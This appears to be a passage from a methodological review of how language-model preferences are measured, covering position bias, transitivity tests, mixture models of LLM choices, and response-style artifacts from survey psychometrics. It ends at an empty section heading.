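Errors in sorting replies can make refusals look like position bias. An early version of the software used by Won and colleagues accepted any "A" or "B" anywhere in a reply. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 draws, with sentences such as "I cannot reduce this choice to A or B". The software extracted a letter from these replies, which made the dilemma look locked. It no longer looked locked once replies had to begin with the chosen letter. Wording also affects how many replies are valid. In Oh and Demberg's study, about 20% of replies were invalid with the original labels. After the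 labels were changed to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly every reply that did not choose "(B)" was invalid.

### Why the studies disagree about paraphrase

Blumer and colleagues found an effect of wording in every case they tested, while Trhlik and colleagues found almost none. Schwager and colleagues found that the form of the prompt often mattered more than its content. Model size may explain part of the disagreement, because Schwager and colleagues used small models and Trhlik and colleagues tested paraphrases on a model with 70 billion parameters. It can't explain all of it, because Blumer and colleagues found that wording changed the choices of even recent models from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, and two of the four model families that Schwager and colleagues tested became less stable as model size increased.

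Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a paraphrase. Schwager and colleagues measured the largest effects from changes to the instructions and answer symbols. Rewording the statement itself had a smaller effect, which is more consistent with the results of Trhlik and colleagues. Blumer and colleagues included questions such as "which one would you put first?", which few people would accept as a neutral rewording.

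The effect of wording also depends on the task, because wording can change a choice more when the options are nearly equal. An increase of 0.4 in log-odds raises a choice rate of 0.50 to 0.60, but a rate of 0.95 only to 0.97 (own arithmetic). Models probably have firmer associations with Switzerland and Nigeria than with two arbitrary three-digit numbers.

The choice of test probably explains most of the rest. Trhlik and colleagues kept only decisions that were the same in both orders, about 80% of the total, which removed the choices that small changes are most likely to affect. Their test also adds up the changes over all 105 pairs, so changes in opposite directions partly cancel. Blumer and colleagues instead tested whether rates varied across 50 wordings by more than chance would predict. With up to 400 choices behind each rate, the standard error is about 0.025, so this test would detect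 differences of a few percentage points between wordings (own arithmetic). Both results can be true if paraphrases shift many individual choices slightly without changing the overall ranking. Applying both tests to the same prompts and models would settle the question, but no one has done so yet.

The more sensitive test is the relevant one for mixture models, because they respond to small departures from a single ordering across the whole table of win rates, including departures that cancel out in the overall ranking. Replies pooled over several wordings may therefore not fit a single class, even when the ranking is stable under paraphrase.

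## Mixture models fitted to real language-model choices

Two groups of researchers have fitted statistical models to large tables of language-model choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that a single set of utilities predicts a language model's choices well, and that the fit is better for larger language models. Chawla and colleagues found more than one preference ordering in most of their fits. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two groups measured different departures from a single ordering.

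### One mean and one variance for each option

Mazeika and colleagues assume that the utility of each option varies from call to call, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The utilities of two options vary independently, so

p(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The means give the ranking. An option with a large variance has win rates closer to one half than its mean alone would suggest.

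The researchers fitted this formula to the choices of 18 open and five proprietary models among 500 outcomes. Because there are 124,750 possible pairs, they asked about only some of them, concentrating on options with similar estimated means and few earlier comparisons. The fitted utilities predicted the winner of a new comparison more often for larger models. The probability of a cycle among three options fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% if every choice were a coin toss. The researchers could also predict an option's mean and variance from a model's internal activations, with better results for larger models.

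The accuracy score depends only on which option wins more than half the time, so a single ranking can score well even when the choices come from a mixture. In the earlier example with two orderings, ABC with weight 0.6 and CAB with weight 0.4, the ranking ABC predicts the majority winner in all three pairs, and the majority choices contain no cycle. High accuracy and few cycles are good evidence for a stable overall ranking, but they don't show that there is only one class.

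Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used the same method on GPT-5.1, with 144 classroom scenarios and 102,960 calls. The fitted utilities predicted 92.79% of the majority choices, and 99.78% of the sampled triples contained no cycle. Much of the second figure is due to the design. Each of 48 teaching principles appears in three scenarios: one that follows the principle, one that is neutral and one that contradicts it. Suppose a model always prefers following scenarios to neutral ones, and both to contradicting ones, and its preference between any two scenarios of the same kind is set by a single coin toss. It would avoid cycles in 97.3% of triples (own arithmetic).

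Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are robust to changes in the prompt. They translated the questions into six other languages, altered the punctuation and spelling, rephrased the question, renamed the options, and placed the questions after long extracts from programming tasks. The mean utilities correlated strongly across these versions, and across temperatures the correlation was above 0.99. But a high correlation between means does not rule out separate classes. If the means under two wordings correlate at 0.95, the typical difference for a single option is about a third of the spread among options (own arithmetic). The checks also did not cover the variances or the individual win rates, where a second class would be easier to see.

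Mazeika and colleagues' interpretation of a constant letter as a sign of indifference also needs checking. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when asked to choose between $3,000 and a car, but it consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They also show that, across many models, the utilities predict new choices better after averaging over both orders.

An ordinary position bias would produce the same results, because a bias towards "A" can outweigh a weak preference in both orders. Averaging would still improve the fit, because it removes most of the bias whether the underlying preference is zero or weak. Yin and colleagues found that a higher temperature revealed preferences behind most of the locked pairs, which suggests that the preference is often weak rather than zero. In that case the averaged rate of one half is slightly wrong, and the fitted variances may absorb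 some of the error, as extra classes can.

### The evidence for several orderings

Chawla and colleagues tested their seven open models, which have 7 to 35 billion parameters, on four tasks of 50 options each. One task used the Moral Machine question, and another asked which of two jokes is funnier. The other two, which have correct answers, asked which US city has more people and which radioactive isotope has the longer half-life.

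They first tested whether the choices break strong stochastic transitivity more than sampling noise would. The test has four steps:

1. Calculate each option's average win rate against the other 49, known as its Borda score.
2. Sort every set of three options by Borda score into i, j and k, and calculate how far p(i over k) falls below the larger of p(i over j) and p(j over k). Count the shortfall as zero if it doesn't fall below. Average this over all 19,600 triples.
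3. Fit a curve in which the win rate depends only on the difference between two Borda scores and never falls as that difference grows.
4. Simulate 1,000 tables from the curve, with the same number of replies per pair, and compare their average shortfalls with the real one.

The last step is necessary because noise alone produces some shortfalls. The excess is the real average minus the simulated average.

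On the pooled data, the test rejected the single ordering in nearly all combinations of model and task. In those data, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. They report results for 27 of the 28 model-task combinations, and in all 27 the excess was positive under all eight conditions.

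The researchers then fitted the mixture. The table gives the effective number of classes, with the median excess across the eight conditions in brackets. An asterisk marks fits the researchers flagged because the sampling algorithm had not converged well.

| | Moral Machine | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (0.078) | 1.64* (0.024) | 2.99 (0.017) | 4.08 (0.021) |
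| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (0.026) | 2.00 (0.012) | 2.18 (0.017) | 1.99 (0.019) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (0.086) | 1.00 (0.028) | 1.00 (0.024) | 1.00 (0.041) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (0.033) | 3.12 (0.011) | 1.00 (0.011) | 1.00 (0.031) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (0.092) | 3.49* (0.058) | 4.86 (0.063) | 1.00 (0.077) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (0.039) | 1.88 (0.038) | 3.03 (0.030) | 4.48 (0.055) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (0.086) | 1.00 (0.017) | 1.11 (0.0002) | 2.97* (not given) |

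In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as both a plain Bradley–Terry model and a single-class model that includes coin flips. The gains were largest on the Moral Machine and half-lives.

They also fitted the mixture to human choices from the original Moral Machine experiment, and this fit is the easiest to interpret. The largest class, with 59% of the weight, protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. A second class, with 26%, reverses this and protects doctors, executives and people who cross legally. The remaining 15% has no simple description. We expect people to disagree roughly this way, so the human fit suggests that the method can find real differences in values when they exist.

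The case is serious because the violations persist when wording and order are fixed, the mixture predicts choices on pairs it was not fitted to, and it recovered the scores almost perfectly in simulations with only one true class.

### What the transitivity test rules out

Chawla and colleagues write that no random utility model can explain the violations, but they mean only models with the same noise for every option. The term usually covers any model in which the options' values vary from draw to draw and the option with the highest value is chosen. By that definition, their own mixture is a random utility model. The model of Mazeika and colleagues gives each option its own variance, so it falls outside the narrower family, although Chawla and colleagues list it there.

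The earlier example with one unusually noisy option showed that unequal variances can break the rule. A more extreme case also shows what a mixture would make of such data. Suppose options A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. Then the formula gives these rates (own arithmetic):

| Pair | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | Φ(1 / 0.14) | 1.00 |
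| B over C | Φ(1 / 5.00) | 0.58 |
| A over C | Φ(2 / 5.00) | 0.66 |

Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C every time, so the shortfall is 0.34.

Fitting a mixture model to these rates would yield several classes. The utility of C is below those of A and B in 58% of draws, above both in 34%, and between them in 8%. Three classes with the rankings ABC, CAB and ACB, weighted 58%, 34% and 8% respectively, reproduce the table exactly. The effective number of classes is 2.4.

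DeepSeek's answers about city populations look much like this. Denver is the 19th largest US city. In two classes, with weights of 29% and 12%, it ranks third, almost level with New York. In the largest class it ranks 41st. Denver is also involved in far more violations than the average city. A mean and a large variance for Denver might describe these answers as well as several orderings of all 50 cities.

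The two explanations predict different results when both options are uncertain. DeepSeek's classes also disagree about Detroit. Suppose Denver and Detroit each rank near the top in 41% of draws and near the bottom in the rest. If they vary independently, each clearly outranks the other in about 24% of draws, so neither can win more than about 76% of their direct comparisons (own arithmetic). If whole orderings vary, the two cities can rank high or low in the same draws, and one of them could win almost every time.

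Nobody has compared the mean-and-variance model with the mixture model on the same choices. Chawla and colleagues' only single-ordering baselines were Bradley–Terry models. With 50 options, the mean-and-variance model would be a fairly simple alternative, since it has 98 free parameters and their five-class mixture has 254 (own arithmetic).

Cycles would be stronger evidence against that rival, since under it the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, however large the variances are. The GPT-OSS example about the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a cycle, but it is one triple out of 19,600, and some triples will form cycles by chance. Chawla and colleagues say in their appendix that they report violations of weak stochastic transitivity, which would measure cycles, but their results table leaves these out. They also don't state how many replies they collected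 per condition, which makes it hard to judge how many cycles noise would produce.

The simulated benchmark is even narrower. It assumes that win rates depend on the difference between two options' Borda scores, but in a Bradley–Terry model they depend on the difference between utility scores. The two differences can rank pairs of options differently. Suppose 48 options have utility scores spread evenly between −1 and 1, and two others have scores of 8 and 6. The first of these two beats the second 88% of the time, but their Borda scores differ by only 0.02 because both almost always beat everything else. Two options with utility scores of 0.5 and −0.5 differ by about 0.22 in Borda score, but the better one wins only 73% of the time (own arithmetic). A curve in which win rate always rises with the Borda difference cannot fit both pairs.

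Chawla and colleagues justify the curve with an approximation that holds when the scores are close together. When the approximation fails, the simulated tables contain the wrong amount of noise, which could make the test too strict or too lenient. This matters little when there are many replies per pair, because noise then causes almost no shortfall in the real or simulated tables. The unequal variances are a more serious problem because more data would not remove them.

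### Wording and order in the checks and in the fit

The checks for wording and order can rule out either artifact as the sole cause of violations, but not the two acting together. A constant position bias can break the rule within every fixed order, as the earlier three-option cycle showed, but not in balanced data pooled over both orders. Differences between wordings can break the rule in pooled data, but not within a single wording. Together, the two artifacts could therefore produce violations in both the separate and the pooled data.

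Fixing the wording and averaging over the two orders would remove both artifacts. The appendix describes a table that averages the rates from the two orders with equal weight, but the published results cover only conditions with a fixed wording and order. If the violations remained within each wording after averaging, the remaining artifacts would have to vary between pairs, as some position locks and the random letters might.

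The published numbers allow one further check, and it favours Chawla and colleagues. They sorted the cities from largest to smallest and apparently kept that numbering, so the larger city comes first in every pair in four of the eight conditions and second in the other four. If a model knows the populations well, a constant position bias would reinforce the true ranking in one set of conditions and oppose it in the other. The bias would break the rule only where it opposes the ranking, so the smallest of the eight excesses should be close to zero.

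DeepSeek's scores follow the true populations closely, but its smallest excess is 0.0133, not far below its median of 0.0168. A constant position bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of its violations. For Gemma 4 31B, the smallest excess is 0.0035 and the median is 0.0112, so the bias may explain more of its violations. The check doesn't work for the jokes or the pedestrians, since their numbering has no known relation to the models' preferences.

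The mixture uses only total wins, pooled over all wordings and both orders, so even a perfect transitivity check would not show where the classes come from. Chawla and colleagues checked whether transitivity violations persist within each condition, but not whether the classes do.

They could test this by fitting the mixture separately for each wording, with the two orders balanced. That would take 112 fits for the 28 combinations of model and task, far fewer than the 720 they ran on simulated data.

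### Violations without classes, and classes with few violations

The table shows little sign that models with larger violations have more classes, as we might expect if several orderings caused the violations. OLMo 3 7B has an excess of 0.077 on half-lives but only one class. On the Moral Machine, Gemma 4 31B has a larger excess than GPT-OSS 20B, but the fitted mixture has one class for Gemma and almost four for GPT-OSS. On jokes, Gemma 4 31B has one of the smallest excesses and more than three classes. Across the 27 combinations with both numbers, the rank correlation between excess and number of classes is 0.21 (own arithmetic), too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

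A low correlation makes the transitivity violations poor evidence for the classes, but it doesn't refute the mixture. Two classes can differ in ways that barely affect transitivity, and the excess violations come from fixed conditions while the classes come from pooled data. The mixture doesn't necessarily explain the violations, since in several cases one appears without the other.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that models without the relevant knowledge settle on a single uninformative ranking. That could explain why a single class fits OLMo's choices about half-lives, but a model that simply guesses should not violate transitivity more than noise would. OLMo may instead combine weak preferences with a position bias. The bias would create violations within each fixed order but largely cancel out in the pooled data. The pooled win rates would then be near one half, which a single class with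 many coin flips could fit. The separate win rates for the two orders would show whether this happened.

### What better prediction shows

The predictions for unseen pairs are harder to attribute to quirks of single pairs. A lock or an odd letter effect confined to one pair can break transitivity, but the mixture could not predict it from the other pairs. The gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives therefore suggest a pattern shared across pairs.

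Such a pattern could still be an artifact if it follows features of the options, as in the earlier example of a wording that makes a model harsher on executives. Refusals could have the same effect if they were more common when a child would die. Unequal variances also carry over to the held-out pairs, since an option that is uncertain in the training pairs will be uncertain there too. Pooling over orders or temperatures can produce an S-shaped curve that differs from the Bradley–Terry curve, and this difference would also carry over.

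Chawla and colleagues mention three explanations from social choice theory for cycles in choices (comparisons along several dimensions, correlated noise, and the averaging of several orderings) but develop only the third. In a model with several dimensions, a chooser might compare two pedestrians by both age and lawfulness, with no hidden class. If a mixture outperforms a model with one score per option, that shows one score is not enough, but not which richer model is right.

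They also write that the advantage is small or absent on jokes and city populations because the fits there are close to a single class, but the class counts conflict with this explanation. Five of the seven models have more than 1.5 effective classes on jokes, and four have more than two on populations, where OLMo's 4.86 is the second-highest figure in the study. If extra classes hardly improve prediction on these two tasks, there is little reason to treat them as separate orderings.

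### Classes in questions of fact

The two factual tasks serve as a control because facts such as Denver's population don't depend on a model's values. If the classes reflected values, these tasks should produce fewer classes than the other tasks. The average effective number of classes is almost the same, at 2.3 for the factual tasks and 2.4 for jokes and moral dilemmas (own arithmetic).

Chawla and colleagues respond by calling the classes value pluralism in moral and aesthetic tasks, and structured confusion in factual tasks, meaning persistent errors about particular items. This is possible, but the statistical method doesn't distinguish the two. A model can be persistently confused about a pedestrian in a moral task as well as a city in a factual one, perhaps because the description is unusual or the crossing signal is hard to interpret. Researchers need evidence from a class's content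 or from further experiments before they can call it a system of value.

The clearest pair of competing moral views in the study comes from people, and the language-model classes give weaker evidence of such views. Chawla and colleagues describe the Moral Machine classes of only two language models in detail. Gemma 4 31B has one class, which resembles the largest human class (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B has two main classes, but neither matches a human ethic. One of them protects pregnant women and sacrifices a child in a stroller, and the researchers say these classes are hard to interpret cleanly.

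They also compare classes between models. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS, for example, have dissimilar overall rankings but some similar classes. Agreement between separately trained models would be a useful sign that a class is real, but some agreement will occur by chance. Two models with five classes each have 25 pairs to compare. If the scores of the 50 options were unrelated, the highest of the 25 correlations would typically be about 0.28 (own arithmetic). The chance level is probably higher in the Moral Machine, where many options share a type of pedestrian or a crossing signal.

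Chawla and colleagues acknowledge the lack of independent validation and the possibility of correlated noise, and note that a more flexible curve could account for variables such as order. Correlated noise would arise if, for example, a model gave more weight to age in some calls than in others, so that the scores of all young pedestrians moved together. If that weight varied continuously, a mixture model would divide a continuum into a few classes.

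They could also reply that they only claim the model behaves as if it had several orderings, so a class that depends on the wording still describes its behaviour. This is a fair defence of the mixture as a summary, but their practical argument is stronger. Each user receives a single reply, so an overall ranking can hide large differences between the answers that users get. That is true whatever causes the classes, but the remedy depends on the cause. Developers should look at how users phrase their questions if the answer depends on the wording, and at how the model reaches its answer if it varies when the prompt stays the same.

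### Latent variables in questionnaires

Unlike single comparisons, questionnaires can show which answers occur together. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, put two personality questionnaires with 102 statements into a single prompt and collected 401 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, at temperatures from 0 to 1. They compared these with answers from 365 people by factor analysis, which looks for hidden variables that make groups of answers rise and fall together. Factors are continuous, whereas the classes in a mixture are separate groups, but the problem of interpretation is the same.

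In the human answers to the general personality questionnaire, the factors broadly matched the intended traits. In the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, most factors had no clear meaning, and the first consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements. Agreeing with such a statement, for example "I rarely express my opinions in group meetings", counts against the trait, so analysts flip its score before the analysis. If a run gives every statement a slightly higher rating, all the flipped scores fall together, whatever the statements are about. This may be why the models' first factor grouped statements by scoring direction rather than by trait.

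Peereboom and colleagues had mixed many temperature settings, which could have caused the earlier result. They therefore collected another 401 sets of answers at each of ten fixed temperatures, and still found no sensible structure. On the second questionnaire, which measures dark traits, the answers of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not meet the conditions for factor analysis. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some statements every time, so the researchers could not use factor analysis on its answers to either questionnaire.

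GPT-3.5 had a higher average score than people for "sadistic cruelty", but comparing the averages is misleading because the scores evidently did not measure the same trait in both. GPT-3.5's cruelty scores had a correlation of 0.40 with its scores for honesty and humility, whereas the correlation in people was −0.33.

Peereboom and colleagues treated each model as a population from which every run draws a new respondent. They point out that a model might instead resemble one individual, in which case repeated runs would show mostly noise and could not validate a questionnaire. Anyone who fits classes to repeated runs also assumes that the model is a population. The three models they tested are now old, but poor fit has also been found elsewhere. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work in which models' answers looked internally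 consistent by a standard measure but did not fit the structure found in human answers.

Whether a model's values appear organised may depend partly on how they are measured. The review *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes an approach that infers values from a model's free text instead of its ratings. The resulting profiles largely reproduced the structure that psychologists find in human values. The absence of that structure in questionnaire answers is therefore only weak evidence that a model has no organised values, and an unexpected factor is likewise weak evidence for a hidden structure.

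In a much larger study, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) compared 50 language models on 45 questionnaires, sending each statement in a separate request. They reduced every questionnaire to one score per model and found that a single dimension explained 47.1% of the variation in these scores. The questionnaires cover subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty, so when two models score differently on one questionnaire, the difference may not reflect the trait that questionnaire was designed to measure.

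To interpret the dimension, three raters judged the content of 300 statements without seeing the models' answers. Models at one end agreed more readily with statements about inner experience, and models at the other end with socially desirable statements. Social desirability was more strongly associated with the dimension, but six rated properties together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how closely statements followed it. Asking the models to answer as a typical human reduced their disagreement on statements about imagery, inner speech and empathy, among others. The dimension seems to depend partly on whether a model is willing to describe itself as having experiences.

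The dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across models shows how a general habit of answering can look like a broad personality difference. An analyst who pooled questionnaire answers from several models and fitted classes might find an "emotional" group and a "reserved" group that differ mainly in this habit. Because the study examined differences between models, it cannot show that a single model answers like several different respondents.

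*Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas* (2026) applies latent class analysis, the survey version of a mixture model, to five yes/no indicators, each recording whether a generated persona mentions a certain feature. Five indicators allow 32 patterns of answers, whose proportions contain 31 independent numbers. A model with six classes needs 35 parameters, so the data cannot identify it. One with five classes needs 29, which leaves only two degrees of freedom for testing its fit. The researchers therefore compared mainly models with one to four classes. These classes describe groups of generated personas. To test whether one language model answers like several different respondents, a researcher would have to fit classes to repeated sessions under the same prompt, and neither this study nor the comparison of 50 models did so.

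## What survey research knows about response-style classes

Psychologists encountered false classes long before anyone gave a questionnaire to a language model. People have habits of answering that depend little on a question's content, and a mixture model can sort people by these habits instead of by their opinions. Survey researchers have worked out how this happens and developed several corrections. But each correction relies on an assumption about people, and some of these assumptions fail for language models.

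### Four habits of answering

The best-known habit is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement whatever it claims. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe an answer on a rating scale with a simple formula:

answer = m + k × (trait − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, and k is +1 for a statement that indicates neuroticism, such as "I worry about things", and −1 for a reversed statement, such as "I keep my cool". The response bias b raises or lowers all of a respondent's answers by the same amount, and acquiescence is a positive b.

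On a scale from 1 to 5, a person with a trait of 4 and no bias gives a 4 to the statement about worrying and a 2 to the one about keeping cool. A person with a trait of 3 and a bias of 1 gives both statements a 4. If the questionnaire asks only about worrying, their answers are the same, and a mixture model will put both people in a "neurotic" class.

Extreme responders prefer the ends of the scale, so they answer 5 where other people with the same opinion answer 4. Middle responders prefer the centre or an answer such as "?". Psychologists often look for such groups with the mixed Rasch model. In an ordinary Rasch model, the log-odds that a person agrees with a statement equal the person's trait minus the statement's difficulty. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a person compared with a statement. Rost's *Rasch Models in Latent Classes* applies the formula within each class but gives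 every class its own difficulties, without assuming in advance how a class orders the statements. In versions for rating scales, each step from one answer to the next also has a difficulty, so classes can differ purely in how they use the scale.

*Investigating the functioning of a middle category* applies a model of this kind to several scales of a personality questionnaire. For most of the scales, two classes fitted better than one. The classes differed most consistently in their use of the middle answer, a question mark, which most people almost never chose and a smaller group chose much more often. The two classes therefore describe how people use the question mark rather than two types of personality.

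Extreme responding produces similar results. On the NEO-FFI, a short personality questionnaire, a mixed Rasch model separates people who prefer the ends of the scale from people who prefer the middle, at least for neuroticism, agreeableness and conscientiousness. People in the extreme class for one trait tend to be in it for the others, which suggests a general habit. But they also score higher on extraversion and conscientiousness. Outgoing people may answer more emphatically, or the habit may inflate the scores, because choosing 5 instead of 4 raises the average wherever most people already answer above the midpoint.

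Careless responding takes several forms. *Identifying the Types of Insufficient Effort Responders*, a thesis that applies latent class analysis to five existing data sets, distinguishes conscientious respondents from those who answer at random and those who answer in a pattern. Removing the careless groups changed the reliability of the scales only slightly. But a small careless group can change the apparent structure of a questionnaire much more than its reliability.

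### How a few careless people create a second dimension

Woods (2006), in *Careless Responding to Reverse-Worded Items*, simulated people who read a few statements, guess what the questionnaire is about, and then overlook that some statements are worded in the opposite direction. Each simulated questionnaire had 23 yes/no items measuring a single trait, 10 of them reversed. A careless respondent's answers to all 10 reversed items were the opposite of what they should have been. Woods varied the share of careless people from 0 to 30%, used samples of 250, 500 and 1,000, and generated 1,000 data sets for each combination.

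She then fitted one model with a single factor and another with separate factors for the ordinary and reversed items. The table gives the average results for samples of 1,000. A comparative fit index (CFI) of 1 means a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95.

| Careless respondents | CFI, one factor | CFI, two factors | Correlation between the two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
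| 5% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 30% | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.30 |

With 10% careless respondents, most researchers would reject the single factor, even though every item measures the same trait. At 30%, the two factors look like only loosely related traits. The correlation falls because careless people's answers to the reversed items have the wrong sign. If a share c of people are careless, the covariance between an ordinary and a reversed item is multiplied by 1 − 2c, so 10% careless people remove a fifth of it (own arithmetic). Woods found somewhat lower correlations than this calculation implies.

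A second factor can appear as extra classes if the analyst fits a mixture model instead. For people who score one unit higher on the reversed-item factor than on the other factor, every reversed item is easier by the same amount, just as if they belonged to a class with its own item difficulties. Each different gap between the two scores gives another class. *A Relation between a Between-item Multidimensional IRT Model and the Mixture Rasch* derives this connection formally. A researcher can therefore describe the same data with two dimensions or with several classes, and in Woods's simulation neither description would be informative about the trait.

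The simulation shows that carelessness alone can produce a second factor, but not that it is the usual cause. Woods points to real questionnaires with the same problem, such as the Fear of Negative Evaluation scale, which has 17 ordinary and 13 reversed items and fits two factors better than one. The ordinary items were also more closely related to other measures of social anxiety, so the reversed items may be worse questions. *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) discusses another possible explanation, that some people lack the reading skills to handle mixed wording. The remedy depends on which explanation is right, since simpler statements would help weak readers but do little for people who are not paying attention.

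### One group behind several classes

Classes can also appear when everybody answers carefully. Suppose one group's scores follow an exponential distribution, with many low values and a long tail of high ones. One normal distribution fits these scores badly. Two normal distributions, a narrow one over the low scores and a wide one over the tail, improve the log-likelihood by about 0.25 per person. With 100 people, twice the total gain is about 50, which exceeds the BIC penalty of 14 for the three extra parameters (own arithmetic). The analyst would report a large group of low scorers and a smaller group of high scorers, although the data came from one population.

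Bauer and Curran raised this problem for growth mixture models, which sort people by how they change over time. Muthén replied in *Statistical and Substantive Checking in Growth Mixture Modeling*. He discusses tests that compare one non-normal class with several classes, but he also argues for checking what the classes mean. As an example, he sorts pupils by their progress in mathematics between grades 7 and 10 and uses poor progress to predict who later drops out of school. This is a reasonable answer, but such a prediction doesn't prove that there are separate groups. If dropping out becomes steadily more likely as progress gets worse, any split into pupils with poor and good progress will predict it.

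In *Factors Affecting the Adequacy and Preferability of Semiparametric Groups-Based Approximations*, Sterba, Baldasaro and Bauer (2012) treat such groups as a way to approximate continuous differences when theory gives no reason to expect a normal distribution. Classes used this way are a convenient summary, no more real than the bars of a histogram, and their number depends on how closely the analyst wants to match the distribution of those differences.

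The Rasch model assumes that agreement with every item depends equally strongly on the trait, which may be false. Suppose items X and Y are equally difficult for an average person, but the log-odds of agreeing are 0.5 times the trait for X and 2 times the trait for Y. A person with a trait of 1.5 then agrees with X 68% of the time and with Y 95% of the time. At −1.5, the rates are 32% and 5% (own arithmetic). Y is therefore easier for high scorers and X is easier for low scorers, but a Rasch class allows only one order of difficulty. A mixed Rasch model can fit the data better with two classes that rank the items in opposite orders, even though a single trait explains all the answers. An unusually noisy option can similarly add Bradley–Terry classes.

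### Scale and taste in choice surveys

Choice surveys have a further problem, because people differ in how consistently they choose. Suppose that for one traveller, each extra pound lowers a train ticket's score by 0.2 and each extra minute lowers it by 0.04. This traveller would pay 20 pence to save a minute. A second traveller, with weights of 0.1 and 0.02, would pay the same. If a train costs £5 more and arrives 50 minutes earlier, the first traveller takes it 73% of the time and the second 62% (own arithmetic).

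A mixture model with enough data will put them in different classes, and it is tempting to call one class more sensitive to price. But they make the same trade-off and differ only in scale, as a language model does at two temperatures. A difference in taste would change the ratio of the weights. A scale-adjusted model therefore gives each respondent a preference class k and a scale class q:

p = s(scale of q × score gap in k)

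Two preference classes and two scale classes can describe four groups of people with only two sets of scores. The model assumes that inconsistency shrinks every gap between scores by the same factor. If tiredness makes someone careless about travel times but not about prices, the ratio between the time and price gaps changes, and the model will misclassify the effect of tiredness as a difference in preference. It can also misclassify stronger preferences as greater consistency. Someone who cares twice as much about both money and time gives the same answers as someone who cares an ordinary amount but chooses more consistently, and no choice data can distinguish the two.

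Item position also matters in best–worst surveys, where people pick the best and worst items from a short list. If the survey shuffles each list, a person who always picks the top item as best will seem to like everything about equally and may end up in an "indifferent" class. If some items appear near the top more often than others, that person's answers will raise those items' scores.

Some respondents never make a trade-off. People who answer "neither" every time form a class with a very high score for opting out, and their answers give no information about the other options. If someone always picks the cheapest ticket, any price weight large enough to outweigh everything else fits their choices, so the estimated weight grows without limit. Researchers can't tell from the choices alone whether this person really puts price first or has found a quick way to finish the survey.

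### What the remedies assume

The oldest remedy is balanced wording, in which half of the statements are reversed. After the analyst flips the scores of the reversed statements, b raises half of the scores and lowers the other half, so it cancels out of the average. Reversed statements also help the analyst spot people who give every statement the same answer. *More than just noise*, a review of the effects of careless answering, notes that identical answers can be valid on a scale without reversals.

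Balanced wording works only if a reversed statement measures the same trait equally well and people notice the reversal. Woods's results show that when people don't notice, this remedy for acquiescence can create the structure it was meant to prevent. Woods also mentions Barnette's proposal to leave all statements in their normal form and reverse the order of the answers for some of them, so that they run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Barnette found that this worked better than reversing the statements.

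Analysts can account for a response habit in the analysis instead of the questionnaire by adding a style factor, a hidden variable that shifts a person's answers in one direction whatever the statements mean. In *Reversed Item Bias*, Weijters, Baumgartner and Schillewaert distinguish acquiescence, careless responding and confirmation bias, which is a tendency to think first of whatever supports a statement as worded. Most such models assume that the habit affects every item about equally and is unrelated to the trait being measured.

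A better-fitting model doesn't necessarily give better scores for individual people. *Modeling Wording Effects Does Not Help in Recovering Uncontaminated Person Scores* concludes this about models with a common style factor. For example, a very neurotic person who overlooks the reversed items, the kind of carelessness Woods simulated, answers 5 to everything. The formula by Meyer and colleagues then gives a trait score of 3 and a bias of 2, the same as for an average person with a strong habit of agreeing (own arithmetic). A style factor can therefore account for the inconsistent answers without recovering the person's actual trait level.

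Another approach is to give careless people a class of their own and then ignore it. Uglanova, Nagy and Ulitzsch (2026), in *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding*, study when this works. The careless answers have to differ enough from the attentive ones, which is a problem if careless people give common answers.

Sometimes the extra class comes from just two items. If a survey asks "Do you often worry?" and later "Are you a worrier?", the two answers will agree more closely than the trait predicts, which violates local independence. In a survey with ten yes/no questions, another class adds 11 parameters, while a direct link between these two questions adds one (own arithmetic). The analyst has to know which items to link, and a model with too many links can fit the data without a class that really exists. For a language model that answers many questions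 in one session, a link between each answer and the previous one would be a natural way to represent carry-over.

### Do language models have human response styles?

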